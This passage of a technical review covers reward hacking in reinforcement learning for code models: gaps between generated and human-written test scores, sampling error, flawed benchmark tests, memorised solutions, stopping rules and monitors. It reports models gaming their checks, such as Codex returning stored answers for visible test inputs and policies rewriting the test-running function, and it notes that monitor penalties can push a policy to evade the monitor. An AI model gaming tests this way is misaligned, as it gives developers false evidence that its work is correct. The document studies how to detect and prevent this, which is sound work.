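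Other researchers report a gold score to compare test suites. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) tracks LiveCodeBench accuracy during training with 16 generated or 16 original tests per problem, and concludes that the generated tests are highly effective for training. To prevent reward hacking, the team first removed problems whose only public test appeared in the question. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored higher on LiveCodeBench with their improved generated tests than with the original CodeContests tests. Better tests led to better policies in both comparisons, but neither was designed to find when a reward stops tracking correctness.

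Some of the clearest declines come from rewards that use no tests. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained a model on LiveCodeBench problems with its own confidence as the reward, and the model's pass rate on those problems fell from 16% to 10%. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a late collapse in reasoning accuracy when a model learned to win approval for wrong answers. Outside code, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a model to score medical answers against a list of criteria. On a separate set of medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

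The table covers runs that report a gold score, whether or not they plot the reward beside it.

| Run | Reward | Gold measure | Steps | What happened to the gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, 7B model | Passing all of its own tests, with no training in test writing | Average of six benchmark scores | 150 | Ended lower |
| Fan and colleagues, 7B model also trained to write tests | Selection based on its own tests | Average of six benchmark scores | 150 | Ended higher |
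| Wang, Yang and colleagues | Tests from a specially trained 4B model | Coding benchmarks | 150 | Ended higher, by about as much as with trusted tests |
| He and colleagues | TACO's tests | LiveCodeBench | Best of first 100 | Slightly lower for single attempts |
| He and colleagues | HardTests | LiveCodeBench | Best of first 100 | Slightly higher for single attempts |
| Zhang | MBPP's few human-written tests | Larger generated suite, new problems | 400 and 800 | Rose |
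| *AceReason-Nemotron* | Contest tests, some of them weak | Evaluation problems | Not comparable | Dropped suddenly midway |
| Xu, Chen and colleagues | Agreement on generated inputs | Hidden tests | Up to 150 | Nearly flat for one attempt, fell for 16 |
| Khalifa and colleagues, after cheating examples | A test the policy can edit | Exact check of the puzzle | A few hundred | Collapsed in the most affected models |
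| *Rubric Dropout*, medical answers | Criteria scored by a model | Separate medical questions | 600 | Peaked near step 240, then fell |

The code runs don't all follow the same pattern. The rewards that worked came mostly from stronger tests or from a test writer that had itself been trained. Zhang's experiment is the exception: weak tests did not measurably harm small models on short exercises.

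Most of the experiments with generated tests stopped at 150 steps or earlier, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400. A steady rise over 150 steps doesn't rule out a later peak. In the medical run in *Rubric Dropout*, for example, the gold score was still rising at step 150 and peaked later.

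## What the size of the gap measures

Suppose that after training, a policy passes 90% of the generated test suites and 66% of the human-written ones. The policy may have learned to game its reward, but the 24-point gap could also come from generated tests that were weak from the start, problems that differ in difficulty, chance, or mistakes in the human-written tests. The two pass rates alone aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

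### Four pass rates

A developer can run both kinds of tests on training problems and on new problems, which gives four pass rates. The figures below are invented.

| Problems | Generated tests | Human-written tests |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 90% | 70% |
| New | 85% | 66% |

The top left and bottom right figures differ by 24 points. On the training problems, both suites judge the same programs, so the 20-point drop from 90% to 70% comes from weak tests. The further 4-point drop to 66% comes from the change of problems, and it measures poor transfer if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. A developer can make the difficulty comparable by setting aside a random share of the problems before training.

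The fourth figure, the 85% pass rate on generated suites for new problems, helps show what kind of shortcut the policy has learned. The gap is 20 points on training problems and 19 on new ones, so the weak tests are about as easy to satisfy on problems the policy has never practised. A general habit, such as assuming sorted inputs, would produce this pattern. If the policy passed only 70% of the generated suites for new problems, the gap there would be 4 points, and most of the 20 points on training problems would come from errors specific to the suites it trained on.

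Neither pattern proves gaming. If the human-written tests make no mistakes, the gap on any set of programs is

gap = (1 − c)f − cr

where c is the share of programs that are correct, f is the share of wrong programs that the generated tests accept, and r is the share of correct programs that they reject. A model that has never trained on these tests can have a gap too.

### The gap before training starts

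Human-written tests often include cases that a generated suite lacks. He and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks for the total length of all paths to the root of a tree, a branching network in which every node has one such path. A simple program walks each path separately. In a typical random tree with 100,000 nodes, the paths are short and the program needs at most a few million steps. If the nodes form a single chain, it needs about five billion steps and runs out of time. The program would pass a generated suite of random trees, but a contest setter's suite would probably include the chain.

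Writing the simple program doesn't require having seen or exploited a test. Such programs are common. He and colleagues report that 46% of the programs that pass the CodeContests tests use a correct method but are too slow for the human-written tests. A policy that writes such programs has a gap before its first training step.

A training run is therefore best judged by how much the gap has changed from its starting value. A developer can measure the starting gap by running both suites on the untrained policy. If that policy passes 50% of the generated suites and 35% of the human-written ones, its gap is already 15 points. If the scores after training are 90% and 70%, the gap is 20 points, and training has added only 5 of them.

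Measuring failures before revision mattered in the patch-revision experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, because more than a fifth of the Claude patches that passed their generated test already failed the hidden tests. Revision raised that share by less than four percentage points. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of 33 studies and benchmarks, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) also point out that the shares before and after revision describe different groups of patches, because revision increased the number that passed. They see the rise as a concern about that revision method, not as proof that using tests to revise code always makes it worse.

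The change in the gap can also understate a problem. Suppose the generated tests in the example reject no correct programs. Before training, 65% of all programs are wrong and 15% of all programs are wrong but pass, so the tests accept 23% of the wrong programs. After training, those figures are 30% and 20%, so the tests accept 67% of the wrong programs. The gap has grown by only a third, from 15 to 20 points, but a wrong program is almost three times as likely to pass. If the acceptance rate had stayed at 23%, the gap would have shrunk to about 7 points, because fewer programs were wrong.

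Even this rise can come from ordinary progress. A policy that used to write programs that crashed may now write programs that fail only in one unusual case. These programs pass the generated tests but fail the human-written ones, so the gap grows. To tell whether this has happened, a developer can compare the false passes from the start and end of training. Programs that are nearly right suggest ordinary progress, while programs that ignore part of the task suggest a learned shortcut.

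Some starting gaps are negative. Lu and colleagues tested fixed sets of patches, so no policy was being trained on the generated tests. On DeepSWE, one of their three task sources, the tests written by the GPT-5.6-sol agent accepted 34.26% of correct patches and at most 3.18% of incorrect ones. If half the patches were correct, the pass rate on these tests would be more than 31 points below the rate on the official tests. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the same agent's tests accepted 79.19% of correct patches, and with the same half-correct mix their pass rate would be 2 to 10 points below the official rate. The choice of tasks alone can therefore change the gap by more than 20 points.

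### Hidden tests that add no new requirement

Hidden tests drawn at random from the visible suite, like those of Gabor and colleagues, miss the same kinds of errors as the visible tests. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues instead made the hidden tests differ from the visible ones in one planned way, by combining features that the visible tests check one at a time.

The 30 tasks range from a JSON parser with about 1,500 lines of code to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. Together they have 1,779 visible tests and 2,783 hidden ones. The written specification for each task states that people will use the features together, so the hidden tests stay within its requirements. A reference program passes both suites, which proves that the tests don't conflict.

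The researchers ran Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent paired with several models. Each agent wrote a program, ran the visible tests and revised its work over many steps. Three search methods controlled the revisions. One improved a single program step by step, another did the same but kept the version with the best score on the visible tests, and the third could branch from the best version in several directions.

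In most settings the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points under each search method. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, though none reached zero.

The gap also grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). It may also reflect the type of software, since most of the shortest tasks are in Python and almost all the longest are in C.

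Zhao and colleagues measured the gap at every step of the search and found that the typical gap stayed above zero throughout, so more search did not remove it. For Codex and Claude Code, the gap started smaller and rose later in the search. These step-by-step measurements are more informative than the final gap alone because they compare each agent with its own earlier work.

In one extreme run, Codex wrote a real C compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a program that recognised the visible test inputs and returned stored answers. The search method chose this second program because it passed 97% of the visible tests, even though it passed none of the hidden ones.

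SpecBench is less useful for comparing human-written tests with generated ones because it does not report who wrote most of its hidden tests. The C compiler task is a partial exception, since 150 of its 299 hidden tests come from the GCC torture suite, an established collection of tests for C compilers.

A positive gap can appear without reward hacking, because a hidden test can be harder without adding a requirement. Suppose each feature of a database works in 95% of situations, independently of the others. A test of one feature passes 95% of the time, and a hidden test that needs three features passes 0.95³, or about 86%, of the time. The gap is 9 points, even if the program's author made only ordinary mistakes and never looked at a test. Zhao and colleagues would count this gap as reward hacking, because they reason that a program that truly meets the specification would pass both suites.

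The researchers' own results also suggest that the gap measures more than deliberate exploits, which were rare in the programs they inspected. Far more often, the features worked individually but could not share information. One database with this problem passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, and the researchers say the agent that wrote it was not hacking deliberately.

They also added tests of combined features to the visible suite. If the agents had neglected combinations only because no visible test rewarded them, the gap should have closed. It fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly moved on several other tasks. The researchers conclude that some combinations are hard to get right.

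Another case is Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers had tested it against the GCC torture suite and had not optimised it for SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all the extra failures came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too. A simpler explanation is that the torture suite never tests for such errors, so nobody noticed that the compiler missed them.

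An earlier study in the same paper has a similar problem. Agents tried to speed up 43 small GPU programs called kernels. The researchers labelled a result as hacking if the kernel ran faster alone but did not speed up the training of a whole model, and 73.8% of results met this definition. But if a kernel takes up 2% of the training time, even genuinely doubling its speed cuts the total by only 1%, which normal variation between runs could hide.

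In all these cases, the visible score overstates how well the software works. The gap measures the size of the overstatement, but someone still has to inspect the programs to find the cause.

### Sampling error

A gap measured on a few hundred problems is uncertain. Suppose a policy writes one program for each of 300 problems, with these results:

| | Passes human-written tests | Fails human-written tests |
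|---|---|---|
| Passes generated tests | 180 | 45 |
| Fails generated tests | 6 | 69 |

The policy passes 75% of the generated suites and 62% of the human-written ones, so the gap is 13 points. Only the 51 programs on which the suites disagree affect it. If x programs pass only the generated tests and y pass only the human-written ones, out of n programs, then

gap = (x − y) ÷ n

standard error = √(x + y − (x − y)²/n) ÷ n

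With x = 45, y = 6 and n = 300, the standard error is about 2.3 points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 17 points. These data are paired because both suites test the same programs. Treating 75% and 62% as results from separate groups would give a standard error of 3.8 points.

This pairing isn't possible when comparing different problems. In the earlier example, the policy passed 70% of human-written suites on training problems and 66% on new ones. With 300 problems in each group, the standard error of that 4-point difference is about 3.8 points, so the apparent poor transfer could easily be chance, unlike the 20-point gap from weak tests.

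Growth in the gap is harder to measure than the gap itself, because both the starting and later figures contain error. If each has a standard error of 2.3 points and the errors are independent, their difference has a standard error of 3.2 points. A rise of 5 points would then be too small to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the developer would need about 960 problems. Using the same problems at both checkpoints usually lowers this number, since a problem that is hard to test at the start tends to stay hard to test.

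Sampling more programs for each problem improves the precision of the estimated gap less than it seems to. Sixteen programs for each of 300 problems make 4,800 results, but a blind spot in one problem's test suite can affect all 16 of its programs. A safer method is to calculate the gap for each problem, average the 300 gaps, and base the standard error on how much they vary.

Lu and colleagues took similar care when they ranked test-writing agents on 619 tasks. The best agent's suites made no mistakes on 9.21% of tasks, and the runner-up's made none on 7.92%. They estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the tasks, using the same sample for every agent each time. They also ran McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where two agents' results differ. The best agent's lead was not statistically significant.

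A gap measured on many models but few tasks can have a narrow confidence interval, as in an analysis by Rajan. Rajan divided 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified into 14 whose tests accepted a wrong patch and 35 whose tests did not. Across 134 systems that others had submitted to the benchmark, pass rates were 14.14 points higher on the 14 tasks than on the 35, after an adjustment for difficulty. The reported 95% confidence interval was 11.80 to 16.48 points.

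That interval describes how consistent the systems were on these 49 tasks. All 134 systems attempted the same 14 tasks with weak tests, so if those tasks were easier for some other reason, every system would score higher on them. For a single system, the standard error from comparing those 14 tasks with the other 35 is around 15 points, and adding more systems does little to reduce it. The result is consistent with weak tests inflating scores, but the interval greatly understates the uncertainty about the size of the effect.

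### Errors in the human-written tests

Human-written tests can also be wrong, and a developer who knows their error rates can correct for them. Suppose a suite accepts 5% of wrong programs and rejects 2% of right ones. If a share c of the programs is correct, the observed pass rate is

0.98c + 0.05(1 − c) = 0.05 + 0.93c

An observed rate of 50% then gives c = 0.45 ÷ 0.93, or about 48%. If the same programs pass 63% of the generated suites, the gap between the generated score and true correctness is about 15 points instead of the observed 13.

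Audits of developers' tests suggest much higher error rates than these. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, partly by having a language model write plausible but wrong patches and then tests to catch them. They reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 top-ranked agents. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

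In one task, Django had to pass a database password to a function that accepts only text. The developers' test used a text password, so 25 patches passed although they would fail if the password were stored as a number. The researchers found a similar rate of weak tests in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, which suggests that harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests.

The correction above uses the share of wrong patches that pass, whereas 19.78% is the share of passing patches that are wrong. The 30 agents made 15,000 attempts. If the stronger tests are right, 6,143 of these failed to solve the task, and the original tests accepted 2,184 of those, or about 36%. With 36% in the correction, an observed pass rate of 50% implies that about 22% of programs are correct. Removing 19.78% of the passing programs would give 40%.

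These answers differ because the leading agents write many near misses, which are the hardest wrong programs to catch. A weaker policy's mistakes are more obvious, so the same suite would catch a larger share of them. A developer therefore can't assume that error rates from a published audit apply to another policy. The developer can instead have people check a random sample of that policy's own programs, including some that failed the human-written tests. The developer should draw a new sample late in training, because the policy's typical mistakes may have changed by then.

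Audits of false fails are harder to turn into a rate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that Rajan cites. Engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called get_annotation, a name that was not in the task description, so correct solutions without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that was not in the description.

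Because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, the overall figure of 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, which means that at least about 16% of the 500 are faulty. The figure also doesn't measure how many correct programs are rejected, since the tests for a faulty task may reject most of them or only a few.

Rajan's 2026 audit covers environments that developers can use for training, and its results depend on how much effort goes into the attack. In the June 2026 version, Claude Sonnet 4 found wrong patches that passed the tests for 9 of the 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks at the first attempt, and for 14 after it used the test failures to improve its attacks. In R2E-Gym, a training collection of 4,578 tasks, a single attack succeeded on 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result. With so few tasks, the true rate for that kind of attack could be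 between about 10% and 50%.

Adding generated tests to a human-written suite can make the suite worse. Rajan had a model write extra tests to block the successful attacks, then ran each one on the official solution, which failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. One test required a Django function to decode HTML symbols, though the function is meant to encode them. A language-model judge that only read the tests had approved such mistakes. Running new tests on a known solution catches these errors, but it doesn't catch tests that reject valid alternatives to that solution. Wu and colleagues note that *SWE-ABS* had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because they rejected valid solutions.

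Sometimes it is unclear which verdict is right. Wu and colleagues describe PatchDiff, an audit of 877 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. It compared each patch's behaviour with that of the developers' fix and found suspicious differences in 260. Reviewers examined 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, often because the task did not specify the right behaviour. The software that reads the test results can also make mistakes. In another audit, correcting it changed the verdict on 79 patches from the same benchmark.

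Correcting for errors in the human-written tests also can't reveal bugs that both the generated and human-written suites miss, unless people check programs that passed both. If neither suite tests negative numbers, a program that mishandles them passes both and adds nothing to the gap, so the gap can be zero even if many programs are wrong.

### When the model has already seen the tests

Public tests and solutions can end up in a language model's pretraining data, which raises the human-test score and usually makes the gap look smaller. Suppose the gap is 20 points on problems that were not in the pretraining data and zero on problems whose solutions the policy has memorized. If a fifth of the held-out problems are memorized, the overall gap is 16 points, even though the policy is no less likely to exploit weak tests on new problems.

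OpenAI found evidence of such leakage in models from three companies. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about SWE-bench Verified tasks for up to 15 turns each, changing its approach as it went. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

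Memory can even help a model pass a faulty test. One Django task required a setting called edit_only, although the description did not clearly specify it. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1 and decided to include it. A model without this knowledge could write an equally good solution and fail, so the human-written test would reward familiarity with Django's history instead of programming skill.

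Rajan cites another sign of memorisation from *The SWE-bench Illusion*, which asked models to name the faulty file from only a description of the problem. The best models were right 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks and 53% on projects outside the benchmark. Memorisation would produce such a difference, though it may partly reflect how easy the faulty files are to guess in each set of projects.

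Subtracting the starting gap removes some of this effect, because the model memorized the solutions before reinforcement learning began. It may not remove all of it, since training could make the policy more likely to use what it memorized. It also does not account for solutions that an agent looks up while it works. When Cursor closed off those sources in the audit described earlier, the score of its own Composer 2.5 model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, a larger drop than Claude Opus 4.8's.

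Wu and colleagues recommend checking for leaked material separately from weak tests, since a task can have either problem without the other. One check for leakage is to compare human-test scores on problems published before and after the model's training data ends. A difference in scores does not prove leakage by itself, because the newer problems may be harder or easier. New tests avoid leakage only if the problem is also new or comes from code that has never been public, because a model that has memorized the correct solution to an old problem will pass any sound test of it.

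## Whether to stop training when the scores diverge

When the gap between the two scores widens during training, the policy may still be improving, or it may be learning to exploit weak tests. A developer can decide in advance which results will end the run, to avoid having to interpret every noisy score as it arrives.

### A stopping procedure

A simple procedure has five steps:

1. Run both suites on the untrained policy and record the starting gap.
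2. At fixed intervals, save a checkpoint and run both suites on programs it writes for the same held-out problems.
3. Stop training if the gap exceeds the starting gap by more than sampling error on two consecutive checks.
4. Return to the checkpoint with the best human-test score.
5. Score that checkpoint once on a second human-written suite that played no part in the earlier steps.

Requiring two consecutive rises in the gap between the scores gives some protection against an unlucky sample. But every check uses the same starting gap, so if that estimate is too low, all the later rises will look too large. Sampling several programs per problem at the start makes the estimate more reliable.

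### Two rules applied to one run

The figures below come from an invented run with a check every 20 steps. For the last column, we assume that every program that passes the human-written tests also passes the generated ones.

| Step | Generated tests | Human-written tests | Gap | Wrong programs among those that pass the generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 40% | 5 | 11% |
| 20 | 52% | 46% | 6 | 12% |
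| 40 | 58% | 53% | 5 | 9% |
| 60 | 66% | 57% | 9 | 14% |
| 80 | 70% | 58% | 12 | 17% |
| 100 | 74% | 59% | 15 | 20% |

The generated-test and human-test scores both rise by 13 points in the first 40 steps. Over the next 60 steps, the generated-test score rises by 16 points and the human-test score by only 6. The gap between them has tripled by step 100, but the policy writes correct programs more often than at any earlier check.

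A rule based on the gap stops training sooner when the suite has more problems. With 300 problems and the error rates used earlier, a change in the gap has a standard error of 3.2 points, so a rise must exceed about 6 points to count. The rises at steps 80 and 100 both exceed this threshold, and training stops at step 100. With 1,000 problems, the threshold falls to about 3.5 points, and training stops at step 80 with a human-test score of 58%.

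A rule based on the gold peak ignores the gap and stops training only after the human-test score falls. Suppose the next four human-test scores are 59%, 58%, 55% and 54%, and the rule requires the score to be more than 3 points below its peak on two consecutive checks. This rule stops the run at step 180 and returns to step 100, where the score was 59%. Compared with the gap rule, which stops at step 80, it runs 100 more training steps and gains one point. If the human-test score had instead climbed to 70%, the gap rule would have missed a 12-point gain. Running past the peak wastes computing time but does not harm the final policy, provided the developer has saved the earlier checkpoints.

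A cautious developer might prefer step 40, the last check before the gap widened. This gives up 6 points of real improvement, but it can make sense if the developer will also use the generated tests to choose which programs to deploy. Out of 100 programs generated, the step-100 policy would then yield 59 correct and 15 wrong programs in use, and the step-40 policy 53 correct and 5 wrong. Step 40 is better if a wrong program does more than 0.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

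The gap rule can also miss a failing run. If training becomes unstable and both scores fall together, the gap may hardly change, so a developer who uses the gap to decide when to stop still needs to watch the human-test score.

### Evidence on stopping early

The best evidence that early stopping can preserve a run's gains comes from mathematics rather than code. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model without the correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a solution earned a reward if its final answer matched the most common one. When the model trained on DAPO, a collection of about 17,400 mathematics problems, its accuracy on separate contest problems at first rose about as fast as it did in training with the correct answers. Accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed,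 while the reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model answered every problem with 1 surrounded by meaningless text, which earned a high reward because the solutions all agreed.

Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out set. Setting aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough to find a stopping point close to the best one for the other sets. A suite this small worked because the collapse was so large. It would not reliably detect a fall of two or three points.

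The KL divergence from the original model also jumped as accuracy began to fall. A developer can measure the divergence without any tests, and could run an extra check when it jumps.

Shafayat and colleagues also tried to prevent the collapse. When they trained on only the easiest third of the problems, accuracy did not collapse in three passes through the data and reached a level comparable to training on all of DAPO with correct answers. They think a collapse could still come with longer training. In another experiment, they took the original model's most common answers before training and kept them fixed. Training was then much more stable and reached similar accuracy.

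A fixed set of generated tests is more like those fixed answers than like a vote that changes with the policy. A program that always returns 1 will fail the tests for most coding problems, so such a complete collapse is less likely in code unless the policy can alter or help write the tests.

Early stopping requires a trusted score. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell. The researchers could see the peak only because they had the correct answers, and they note that a developer without them cannot tell where to stop. In code, held-out human-written tests can show where to stop.

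When training goes well, choosing among checkpoints may improve accuracy little. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied 60 training runs in which models learned to imitate worked solutions to mathematics problems. They chose the checkpoint with the best accuracy on about 310 validation examples, then compared it with the last checkpoint on new problems. The average gain was 0.01 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.33 to +0.35). This suggests that differences as small as those between 57%, 58% and 59% in the invented run are not worth much effort. The result is not evidence against early stopping in reinforcement learning, because these models had no reward to exploit.

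### How often to check

Checks need to be frequent enough to catch a shortcut while it is spreading. In one open-source training environment built on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, the model could pass by writing its own version of the function that runs the tests. Qwen3-4B tried this in about 0.09% of its answers before training, but cheating became dominant within roughly 80 to 100 steps. Checking every 20 steps would give a developer four or five readings in that time, while checking every 100 steps might give none.

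The timing also varies from run to run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) covers 325 training runs on LeetCode problems, most of them with the same loophole, across 33 combinations of starting model, problem order and training settings. It defines the onset of cheating as the first step at which at least half of the sampled programs cheated. A policy that cheated more often before training did not always reach onset sooner, and sampling more programs per problem could lead to earlier onset.

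For eight of the recipes, Deng and colleagues used the median onset in five runs to predict the median in five other runs of the same recipe. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for the least predictable recipe. If onset typically comes at step 90, these errors are about 21 and 40 steps. A developer therefore can't rely on an earlier run to decide when to start checking.

In twenty of the runs, the loophole was more like a weak generated suite, because a program could earn the full reward by passing only the examples shown in the problem. Early on, ordinary incorrect attempts were fairly common among the programs that passed only those examples. Programs that hardcoded the example answers were much rarer, but they eventually dominated. The prompt had asked for the most minimal code possible, which may have encouraged hardcoding. In Zhang's experiment, by contrast, training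 mostly kept rewarding errors that were already common. The false passes from the start of a run may not reveal which shortcut will spread, so a developer should also read new ones at later checks.

Frequent checks can require little extra computation. A typical training step in these LeetCode experiments used 256 programs, so 20 steps used 5,120. Generating one program for each of 300 held-out problems every 20 steps adds about 6% to that number. Generating eight per problem, as *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) did for its mathematics validation problems, adds 47%. That paper describes the computation needed to check every checkpoint as a drawback and notes that developers commonly keep the last one instead.

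An even earlier warning may be possible. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated how likely a model was to use various exploits while they were still rare. In a test with 16 cases, the trend over the first few checkpoints correctly separated the exploits that became common from those that did not. But the group used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, and the test mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data.

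### How repeated use wears out a held-out suite

The policy never learns from the held-out results, so the human-test scores don't affect which checkpoints a run produces before it stops. Choosing the checkpoint with the best score still introduces a bias, because it favours one that happened to do well on those particular problems. If six checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent random error of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.3 points too high on average, or about 2.2 points with 50 checkpoints.

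In the reinforcement learning runs in *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), reporting each run's best checkpoint instead of one at a fixed step raised average scores by 1.7 to 2.0 points. That increase may be partly real improvement and partly luck, but the scores used to choose the checkpoints cannot show how much is due to each.

This bias grows slowly if the policies do not depend on the suite. From a standard bound in Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, it follows that with at least 95% probability, the scores of k policies on n problems are all within

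ε = √(ln(40k) ÷ 2n)

of their true values. With 300 problems, ε is 9.6 points for six checkpoints and 11.8 points for 100. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are much smaller.

The suite becomes less useful as a held-out check faster when its scores influence later training runs. Suppose a developer sees a poor human-test score, changes the order of the problems, trains again and keeps the change if the score improves. After many rounds, the training recipe has adapted to the suite, even though the reward never included its test results. The bound no longer applies, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the guarantee's dependence on the number of policies tested becomes exponentially worse.

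Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, list checking a stopping condition as one way people reuse held-out data. They simulated an extreme case with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. All the labels were random, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. The simulated analyst chose 500 features that seemed to predict the labels in both sets and combined them into a classifier, which was over 63% accurate on the held-out set.

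Blum and Hardt studied competition leaderboards, where participants can submit many entries and see a score for each. A participant can submit random guesses, keep those that score better than chance, and combine them by majority vote. The combined entry scores well on the leaderboard but no better than chance on other data. The gap between the two scores can grow in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples.

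Ordinary use of a test set does much less damage than a deliberate attack. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a real competition with 1,785 scored submissions. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 image and language classifiers and chose the best of 30 settings directly on the test data. In 20 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, this inflated scores on average by less than the normal variation between repeated runs, and the models' rankings barely changed. One possible explanation, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that models with similar predictions give a researcher fewer chances to exploit quirks in the test set. Checkpoints from one training run also tend to resemble one another, so a few stopping decisions probably overfit the held-out tests only slightly.

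A developer can slow overfitting to the human-written tests by seeing less detail in their results. Blum and Hardt's Ladder shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout compares the training score with the held-out score and, if they are close, reports only that. Otherwise it releases the held-out score with random noise added, which it can do only a limited number of times. For code, a script could run the human-written tests and report only whether the gap between the two scores has passed its limit. Thresholdout's mathematical guarantee would not carry over directly, because it assumes that both scores measure the same thing on different samples, while scores on generated and human-written tests can differ from the start.

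Even with these precautions, the chosen checkpoint's score is not independent evidence, because the same tests were used to choose it. The final evaluation therefore needs a second suite. A developer with human-written tests for 1,000 problems could use 700 for monitoring and reserve 300 for the final evaluation. The final score would be less precise with fewer problems, and a score of 58% on 300 problems has a 95% confidence interval of about 5.6 percentage points either way.

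The developer should choose a checkpoint before running the second suite, as Chang and colleagues did in one of their experiments. If the developer then changes the training because of a disappointing result, the second suite has also become a monitoring suite, and the next final evaluation needs new tests. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets for this reason.

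### Repairing the reward

An objection to stopping is that it leaves the faulty reward in place. If the developer resumes training from step 80 with the same tests, the tests will accept the same wrong programs and the gap will probably widen again.

The most direct alternative is to repair the tests. In the median example, the developer would read some false passes, notice that these programs ignore the order of the inputs, and have the test writer produce unsorted inputs for every problem. Training could then resume from an earlier checkpoint, where more groups still contain a correct program to reinforce. Once most programs use the shortcut, the repaired tests may reject every program in some groups, leaving the policy little to learn from.

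Reading failures from the monitoring suite to guide repairs makes that suite less independent, which is another reason to leave the second suite alone. There is also limited evidence on how much a repair helps after a run has gone wrong. Li and colleagues, for example, compared test writers in separate runs and did not replace one partway through a run.

Repair can also be too slow. According to Deng and colleagues, Anthropic reported in an August 2026 post that new loopholes had begun to appear faster than developers could filter or fix them. In that situation, a developer might let training continue and screen out suspicious programs, giving them neither a reward nor a penalty.

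In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested screening and penalties in a LeetCode environment with the loophole described above. They trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps, ten times in each setting. Most runs with a simple penalty for flagged programs still ended in cheating. Larger penalties suppressed cheating more often but also gave the policy more incentive to evade the monitor. Screening was unreliable too, because cheating that the monitor missed still earned the full reward. No method fully prevented cheating without reducing performance, and the researchers concluded that monitoring cannot replace careful design of the training environment.

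The held-out tests themselves could serve as the screen, but their results would then influence training and they would no longer be held out.

Easier problems reduced cheating even without a monitor. Wong and colleagues compared their usual problems, of which the untrained model solved 20%, with an easier set, of which it solved 49%. Cheating took over in all the unmonitored runs on the usual problems and in 60% of those on the easier set, where it also began about 70 steps later on average. This is probably because correct programs earn more of the reward when problems are easier, so training can reinforce them instead of the shortcut.

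The order of the problems also affects when cheating starts. In Deng and colleagues' runs, starting with easy problems and moving to hard ones brought cheating on earlier than many other orders did. They suggest this is because the hard problems, where correct programs are rare, are left until late in training. It may therefore be safer to mix easy problems in throughout. They also built a simulator that predicts when cheating will take over, and used it to choose four orders. In real runs, the onset of cheating came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. This gives the policy more time to learn before cheating spreads, but doesn't close the loophole.

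In Kenton and colleagues' debate method, the model also writes a short criticism of each solution, and the judge reads both before deciding. Accuracy peaked about two points higher than without the criticism and then held steady for much longer. The method needed a word limit, because without one the critic learned to win by writing at length. Another way to change the reward is to include human-test results in it.

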